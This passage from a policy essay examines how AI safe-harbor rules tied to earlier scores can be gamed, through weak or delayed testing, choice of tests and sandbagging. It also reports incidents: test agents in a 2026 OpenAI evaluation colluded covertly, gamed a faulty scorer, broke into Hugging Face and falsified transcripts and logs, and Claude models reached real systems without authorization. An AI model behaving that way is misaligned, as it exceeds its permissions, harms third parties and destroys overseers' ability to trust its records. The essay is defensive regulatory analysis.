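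A simplified version shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a firm earns a bonus *b* for each unit above its target, and each of those units raises the next year's target by a fraction λ of a unit. The effect on later targets shrinks by the same fraction every year. At an interest rate *r*, an extra unit is worth

*b* × *r*/(*r* + λ)

to the firm after it allows for the bonuses it will lose. If the interest rate is 10% and the target rises by half a unit, the firm keeps about 17% of the bonus. If the target rises by a full unit, it keeps 9%. The prior-period rule would raise the assigned level by a full point for every point on the last score, and it would pay no bonus for a high score. As far as the law is concerned, a developer could only lose by scoring well.

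The ratchet effect depends on the planner having incomplete information. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the observation that a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it could produce. A regulator is in the same position with an AI developer.

Competition can weaken the effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports an experiment on workers whose employers could respond to higher output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back substantially without competition and hardly at all with it. AI developers compete, and high scores attract customers and investors. But customers don't choose a model for its ability to help make a virus, and an unreleased model has no customers, so competition does little to stop developers from holding down the scores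 that matter most here.

### Four points on the index

In the invented example, the threshold is 150 and the margin is 10. Suppose the developer's latest model would score 143 in a thorough test. The assigned level for the next run would be 153, so the developer would have to notify the regulator, assess the risks and secure its computers before starting. If the developer's test records only 139, the assigned level is 149, and the developer can train a model that scores 155 without taking any of these steps or facing a penalty.

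The current model is below the threshold whether it scores 139 or 143, so under a law that looked only at finished models, nobody would gain by lowering the score by four points. The prior-period rule creates an incentive to do so. The difference could also pass for measurement error, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's real index is 6.5 points wide.

A developer could get a lower score by testing weakly, for example by giving the model fewer attempts, worse tools or less time. It could then report the result accurately even though the test was poor. The setup alone moved GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by almost 30 points. A developer willing to cheat could go further and make the model underperform on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging*, Van der Weij, Hofstätter, Jaffe and colleagues (2024) got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to score low on tests of dangerous knowledge and normally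 on general ones just by prompting them. Scores can also be too low through no fault of the developer. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that the company's models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believes.

A developer could also test late. Suppose its last measured model scored 130 in March, and it finishes the stronger model in July. If it starts the next run before testing that model, its assigned level is 140 instead of 153. Unreleased models visibly affect the record. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up in its progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the August report disclosed one internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no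 plans to release.

Choosing among tests is subtler, because each score can be honest. Suppose the model's true level is 143 and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single test gives a score below 140 about 16% of the time. If the developer can run five such tests and report the lowest score, it gets below 140 about 58% of the time. When a model is near the limit of what a test can measure, the developer may not even need to run the test again. The interval Cotra gives for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide that a law accepting any defensible figure would let the developer choose between values that differ by a factor of twelve.

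### Ten small steps

If a developer honestly tests every model it trains, small steps make the rule safer. A single run from 130 to 155 is assigned a level of 140, so the model passes the threshold of 150 without precautions. If the developer instead went up 8 points at a time, its models would score 138 and then 146. The next run would be assigned 156, so precautions would be in place before any model reached 150.

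Small steps become a problem when the law excuses them from testing, which a regulator might do to save effort. Anthropic's former fourfold trigger had this effect on its full assessments. Suppose a law waived the full test for any model no more than 10% better than its predecessor. Ten such steps give

1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

If task length doubles every four months, a developer whose last tested model could do two-hour tasks would have one that could do tasks of more than five hours after about five and a half months. Its official baseline would still be two hours.

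### A paper mill's baseline

US electricity markets have already had to deal with manipulated baselines. In the 2000s, New England's grid operator paid large customers to use less power at peak times, and calculated each customer's reduction by comparing its use with a baseline measured earlier.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, describes in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) how a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, raised its own baseline. The mill normally generated almost all of its own electricity. During the five days in July 2007 when the grid operator measured its baseline, the mill cut its generation by 30 to 40 megawatts and bought power from the grid, at an extra cost of $120,000. It then returned to normal operation and claimed the difference from its baseline as a saving.

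Later readings should have corrected the baseline, but it stayed fixed as long as the operator accepted the mill's offers to cut its use. The mill and its consultant made an offer every working day, nearly always at the lowest permitted price, and the operator nearly always accepted, so the inflated baseline lasted more than six months. Electricity customers paid $3.3 million for reductions that never took place, and the mill received $2.8 million of that, more than 23 times what the scheme had cost.

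The grid operator's market monitors referred the matter to FERC in March 2008, and the mill settled five years later. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to return the money and pay a $10 million penalty, but because it was bankrupt, FERC accepted $3.04 million to cover both, only $200,000 more than the mill had received. FERC also fined a second mill $5 million, the consultancy $7.5 million and the consultancy's head $1.25 million, and then had to ask a federal court to enforce those penalties, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Petitions District Court to Affirm Penalties in ISO-NE Demand Response Cases* (2013).

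The mill wanted a high baseline and an AI developer would want a low one, but both have an incentive to distort the measurement. The mill's case was easier to prove because its generator had a normal output to compare with the five days in July. An AI regulator would need similar evidence, such as records of what a developer's staff were getting an internal model to do in the weeks when it scored badly. A ban on manipulation that took five years to enforce would do little on its own, since the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

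### Devices compared with earlier devices

Medical device law lets comparisons build on one another for decades. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can put a new device on the US market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally sold, known as the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way, and the chain can go back to devices sold before Congress created the current system in 1976.

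*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain back more than five decades. It led to an artificial hip that its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. Each comparison covered a limited difference, but the implant combined features that no clinical trial had tested together before the FDA cleared it.

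Evidence on recalls is less clear-cut. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) found that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, involved devices cleared through 510(k). But far more devices take this route than the stricter one that requires clinical evidence, so the figure doesn't establish that 510(k) devices fail more often. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva, Caraballo and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing whether problems carry over from a predicate to the devices that rely on it. It found that new devices relying on a predicate with a serious recall had about six times the risk of a serious recall themselves.

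An AI safe harbor would have one protection that 510(k) lacks, because the prior-period rule compares the assigned level with a fixed threshold every time. The FDA checks whether a new device is as safe as the old one, so a chain of comparisons may never be tested against an absolute standard. The AI rule's protection is only as good as the latest measurement, since a flawed score would pass into the next assigned level much as a flawed predicate passes into the next device. The EU code addresses the same weakness by requiring newer reference models to have gone through the full assessment.

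### Anthropic's August risk report

Developers already publish assessments of their own models, and outside reviews show how much depends on the way results are presented. Cotra explains that the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much to the work. A higher baseline would raise this threshold, which would benefit the developer.

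In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a more tentative private version. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, derived a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

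This is weak evidence of manipulation. Anthropic gave METR the private version, no fine depended on the number, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate. But if a legal duty had begun at 2, one description would have triggered it and the other would not, and both were defensible. The public could not have chosen between them without the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

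In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report relied on an internal staff survey with too few participants and counted one missing answer as a negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that emerged later, but it judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Nothing suggests that the miscount was deliberate, but it favored the company, and readers of the summary alone could not have detected it.

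The August report's contents also list updated definitions of two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Whatever Anthropic's reasons for the updates, a developer that controls the threshold doesn't need to change its score. Raising the threshold from 150 to 155 would free the developer with a score of 143 just as a weak test would. A law would therefore have to set the threshold itself.

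### Matching remedies to routes

Each route to a low baseline has a fairly direct remedy, although none closes its route completely.

| Route | Remedy | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Weak testing | Independent testers with full access to the model | Abilities that the testers also fail to bring out |
| Picking a favorable benchmark | The highest score from a fixed set of tests | Weaknesses that all the tests share |
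| Delaying the test of a stronger model | An expiry date and a testing deadline | Models kept within a small team |
| Small steps that escape testing | A cap on total growth since the last full assessment | Gains that the growth measure misses |

Independent testing would need to go further than it does now. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, relying mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary. In the much deeper investigation that ended in October, METR did not request or receive access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa.

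A developer could also influence its baseline by controlling what testers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and they expect future reviews to have different terms. A legal baseline would be safer if the testers chose the tests, ran them on the version of the model without safeguards, and sent the score directly to the regulator.

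Using the highest of several scores removes the benefit of choosing among them. In the example with five tests, a model with a true level of 143 would score below 140 on all five only about once in 10,000 times. But the rule hurts honest developers with slightly weaker models. A developer whose model has a true level of 137 should have no duties, yet the highest of its five scores would reach 140 about 58% of the time. The regulator could subtract 3.5 points, the average amount by which the highest score exceeds the true level. It would also have to fix the number of tests, since otherwise developers would run only one. The highest score will still be too low if all five tests give the model the same poor tools.

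An expiry date discourages delay. Once the score of 130 from March lapses, a developer that hasn't tested its newer model has no baseline and must rely on its own forecast, with a penalty if the forecast is wrong. The paper mill's frozen baseline had no expiry date. But a six-month limit would still let the developer start its August run on the March score, so the law also needs a testing deadline that developers can't easily move. METR dated Anthropic's unreleased models by the day most employees gained access to them, and a rule could require a test within a month of that day. A company could still limit a strong model to a few researchers, so it might be better to start the month when any team working on the next model gains access.

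A cap limits how far small steps can accumulate. If the law required a full assessment once total growth since the last one reached a factor of two, the developer taking 10% steps could take seven, reaching 1.95 times the starting level, and would need an assessment before the eighth. A cap on training compute would miss gains from better algorithms, but adding an expiry date would at least limit how long those gains could build up.

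Lawmakers could also reduce the reward for a low score by introducing duties in stages, such as notice at 130, a written assessment at 140 and strong security at 150. With a single threshold, a developer just above it could escape every duty by lowering its score a few points, whereas a taxpayer whose instalment is slightly too small pays only slightly more. With stages, a developer that shaved four points off its score would usually have the same duties and would escape one at most. The regulator could then concentrate its most thorough testing on scores just below the security threshold.

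## Late tax and late safeguards

Tax law can rely on last year's tax as a proxy, even though it is often wrong, because taxpayers pay any shortfall later. In the consultant's case, the delay cost the government only about $1,230. The same reasoning supports an AI safe harbor only if a developer that took too few precautions before a run can add the missing ones afterward without leaving anyone worse off. Whether that is possible depends on the precaution.

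| Duty before training | Can the developer make it good later? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to a regulator | Mostly | The information is still useful, but officials have less time to prepare |
| Written risk assessment and records | Mostly | Staff can write them late, but with hindsight |
| Booking outside evaluators | Yes, if nobody uses the model until they finish | Release can wait for the results |
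| Limits on internal use | Partly | The developer can stop further use but can't easily undo the model's past work |
| The decision to train | Partly | The developer can delete a model, but not anyone else's copy |
| Securing the weights | Not after a theft | New security protects only the copies the developer still holds |

Belfield wants governments to have notice of training runs so they can prepare their cyber defenses and evaluators can reserve staff. If a run lasts from January to June and the developer reports it in March, the evaluators lose two months of warning but still have three. Belfield also wants companies to describe their training data, including any biological sequences and the steps they took against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data. A company that kept the data can describe it accurately months later, but if the description reveals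 a problem, the company may have to train the model again.

Evaluators who arrive late can still test the finished model, and earlier versions too if the developer saved copies during the run. The delay matters more if the developer is already using the model. Model 2, the unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August, is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's researchers use it heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). If such a model later turned out to need restrictions, the company could impose them in a day, but the software the model had written would already be in use, perhaps in training its successor. Anthropic's August report makes a similar distinction, assessing reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately.

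A law that required every precaution by the release date would miss models that are never released. Anthropic told the news site Axios that it trains and tests many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events of July 7 to 13. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They relied heavily on other AI agents to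 read this material, although METR acknowledges that those agents were often unreliable.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many were working on tasks that had no solution because of a fault in the test, and they looked for ways to make the scoring system pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An internal research model carried out most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher, attributes roughly 5% of it to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it had never intended to release the internal model.

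The harm occurred while OpenAI was measuring capability, the step a true-up depends on. Calculating the consultant's tax puts nobody at risk, but testing whether a model can attack computers means letting it try, and OpenAI did so without all the safeguards it uses for released models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitoring in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring using what it learned from the incident. Still, secure test conditions should fall outside any safe harbor, so that every developer has to provide them whatever its assigned level.

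Other companies have had similar trouble. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet.

A prior-period rule might not have required precautions before OpenAI trained the internal model. That training began in May and June, when its newest released model was GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) finds that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos were both far above the earlier trend in cyber ability. An estimate based on GPT-5.5's score plus a modest margin would therefore probably have been too low.

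Epoch argues that by the time of the attack, tests of the latest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had already led experts to expect that frontier models without safeguards could carry out such an attack. A safe harbor for starting a run should therefore not cover everything the developer does with the model afterward. Before testing the model on attacks or giving it to staff, the developer should have to work out a new assigned level from the latest scores.

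### Stolen weights

After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model. It could not have done that to a stolen copy, which a thief could train further and pass on.

The research organization RAND rates the protection of model weights from 1 to 5. Belfield explains that level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal insiders, but not the most capable states. No company met that level in September 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. A *Financial Times* investigation, which Mehta summarizes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (December 2026), found that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the newspaper that the two were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

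According to Rosen, stronger security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. These changes take time and can slow research. Unlike a taxpayer with savings, who can pay a shortfall the same day, a developer surprised by a high score can't put strong security in place that quickly.

A law could in theory charge for late security much as the IRS charges for late tax:

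charge = extra chance of theft per month × months late × harm from a theft

Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each month of getting past ordinary security and a 0.2% chance of getting past strong security. Adopting strong security three months late then adds about 2.4 percentage points to the risk of theft. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm, the charge should be about $240 million. The IRS can look up its interest rate, but nobody knows these figures to within a factor of ten. The charge would not compensate the victims unless the law set the money aside for them.

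The harm from a theft may shrink with time, because a stolen model is worth less once anyone can download an equally good one. Epoch cites estimates that GLM 5.2, an openly available model, is about as capable at cyber tasks as models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a thief would be some months ahead of the public. Epoch is unsure the gap will hold, because Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol broke the trend.

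### The jumps that the rule forgives

With a threshold of 150 and a margin of 10, a developer relying on its assigned level skips precautions only if its last model scored below 140, so a new model that reaches 150 has gained more than 10 points. The safe harbor therefore excuses missing precautions only when a model has improved by more than the margin. Early precautions matter most for these large, unexpected jumps, because nobody has had time to study the new abilities or prepare defenses against them.

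A larger margin makes these cases rarer but doesn't otherwise change them. Only one of the 18 steps between successive models on Epoch's index exceeded 10 points, so the safe harbor would seldom have excused much if every developer had measured its latest model before starting the next run. But a rule that works in 17 of 18 cases may still be bad if the remaining case does most of the harm. The tax rule also forgives large jumps, but the loss from late tax grows only in proportion to the shortfall.

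Defenders of an AI safe harbor can reply that the fine it waives would rarely have led developers to take the missing precautions. Suppose precautions cost $50 million and a developer sees a 5% chance that its next model will cross the threshold. The fine alone would make precautions worthwhile for the developer only if it exceeded $1 billion, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. Under the June 2024 draft of California's bill, the largest fine for a first violation on a $100 million run would have been $10 million. Waiving a fine of that size gives up little deterrence when a jump past the threshold is unlikely. A fine large enough to deter developers in those cases would in effect require precautions for almost every run, which the law could do directly.

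The safe harbor could also leave injured people free to sue for negligence. The statute would have to state that relying on the assigned level is no defense to such a claim, because courts often accept compliance with a regulation as evidence of care. Liability works well in a case like Hugging Face's, where the victim and the company responsible are both known. It works less well after a theft, because people harmed with a stolen model may never learn whose it was, and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

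### Tests during the run

A better reply is that the law could extend interim tests from large developers to all developers. Duties would begin once a score exceeded the assigned level, much as annualized instalments are based on income earned so far. In the earlier example, the model scored 144 after three-quarters of the compute had been used and 155 at the end.

Suppose that run takes six months, the assigned level is 140, and strong security takes six weeks to install, the minimum length of Anthropic's recent delay. If the score rises steadily during the last quarter of the run, the model passes 150 about three weeks before training ends. Without interim tests, the developer finishes training, spends a month on the final test and then starts on security. By then the model has been above the threshold for more than seven weeks, and by the time the protection is ready it will have been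 above it for more than thirteen.

With interim tests, the developer gets the score of 144 after four and a half months, sees that it exceeds the assigned level, and starts installing security at once. The model would reach 150 about 25 days later, before the security is finished, so the developer has to pause training for about 17 days. If the test results took two weeks to arrive, the pause would be about a month. The model never passes the threshold unprotected, although a thief could still steal the version that scored 144 and train it further.

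The pause costs money, but OpenAI has shown that a leading company can bear one. After the incident, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and testing. OpenAI says this caused significant delays. A safe harbor could also use small-scale training and testing before a run starts, because a small trial with the new training method would give the developer a more recent score than its last full model's.

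Interim tests miss gains that come late in a training run. They also measure what a model can do, whereas the break-in depended on what the models were inclined to do. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR, in its report, calls it "highly persistent". OpenAI says that the agents that drove the incident used an enormous amount of reasoning effort, and that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Testers would therefore need to check how a model behaves when it can't succeed, as well as how often it succeeds.

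A warning also helps only if someone acts on it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers handling a related outage in July did not understand what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, which staff traced to the agents' message board. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

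OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A legal duty tied to interim scores should likewise begin automatically when a score exceeds the assigned level, so that nobody under deadline pressure has to decide whether the score matters.

The developer would also have to protect the test records from the model. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Greenblatt adds that the agents changed some logs they could reach, but that the investigators did not see them alter the original source of the transcripts. Storing these records where the model can't reach them would be a sensible condition of the safe harbor.

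### What other rules would get wrong

Lawmakers could instead require precautions for every run above a set amount of compute, or for every frontier run. They could also let developers rely on their own forecasts and punish unreasonable forecasts. The table applies each rule to four invented runs, with the threshold still at 150. "Missing" means a developer doing only what the rule required would lack precautions it turned out to need, and "unneeded" means it would take precautions it turned out not to need. The compute trigger is 10^26 operations. The forecasts are honest, and the developer in the first column relies on its assigned level.

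| Run | Prior-period rule | Compute trigger | Every frontier run | Reasonable forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large run, expected gain from 130 to 139 | Right | Unneeded | Unneeded | Right |
| Large run, unexpected jump from 130 to 155 | Missing | Right | Right | Missing |
| Small run with a new method, foreseen jump from 130 to 155 | Missing | Missing | Right | Right |
| Small run, expected gain from 143 to 147 | Unneeded | Right | Unneeded | Right |

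Counting the errors in each column gives an unfair score, because ordinary gains are much more common than large jumps. The errors also affect different people. Unneeded precautions burden developers and delay better models for their customers, while the harm from missing precautions falls on people who may have no dealings with the developer.

A compute trigger gives developers as much certainty as the safe harbor, but it misses more dangerous models as algorithms improve, and the public bears that risk until lawmakers update the threshold. The trigger also can't distinguish between models of similar size. It would have treated OpenAI's internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol alike, though one of them did nearly all the damage. OpenAI's new rule uses capability instead, requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with access to tools. Like the safe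 harbor, this rule uses an earlier model as its reference point, but it does so to set where precautions begin.

Apart from disputes about which runs count as frontier, requiring precautions for every frontier run can err only by requiring some that aren't needed. The unneeded precautions cost less than they seem to, because much of security is a one-time investment. If a secure computing cluster costs an extra $500 million and serves ten runs, the average is $50 million per run, but after the first run a safe harbor that excused the developer from security would save it little of that. The slower pace of work that Rosen describes would continue, however. The burden would be greatest for newcomers, since they would have to pay for the whole system before their first run. Notice and records cost little in any case. Belfield expects documentation to take a small fraction of the time and money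 that a frontier run does.

Punishing unreasonable forecasts gets the most runs right in the table, but only because those results depend on honest forecasts and accurate judges. In practice, hindsight and hidden evidence would lead courts to punish some careful developers and to excuse some careless ones, which would harm the public. This rule also forgives an unexpected jump, since a reasonable developer would not have foreseen it, so it is equally open to the objection made against the safe harbor for forgiving such jumps.

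The two rules treat the foreseen jump differently. An actual-knowledge exception to the safe harbor would remove most of that difference, but it would bring back some of the disputes about what the company believed. Interim tests would catch both jumps in the first column partway through the run without anyone having to establish what the company believed, and the developer would bear the cost of the pause.
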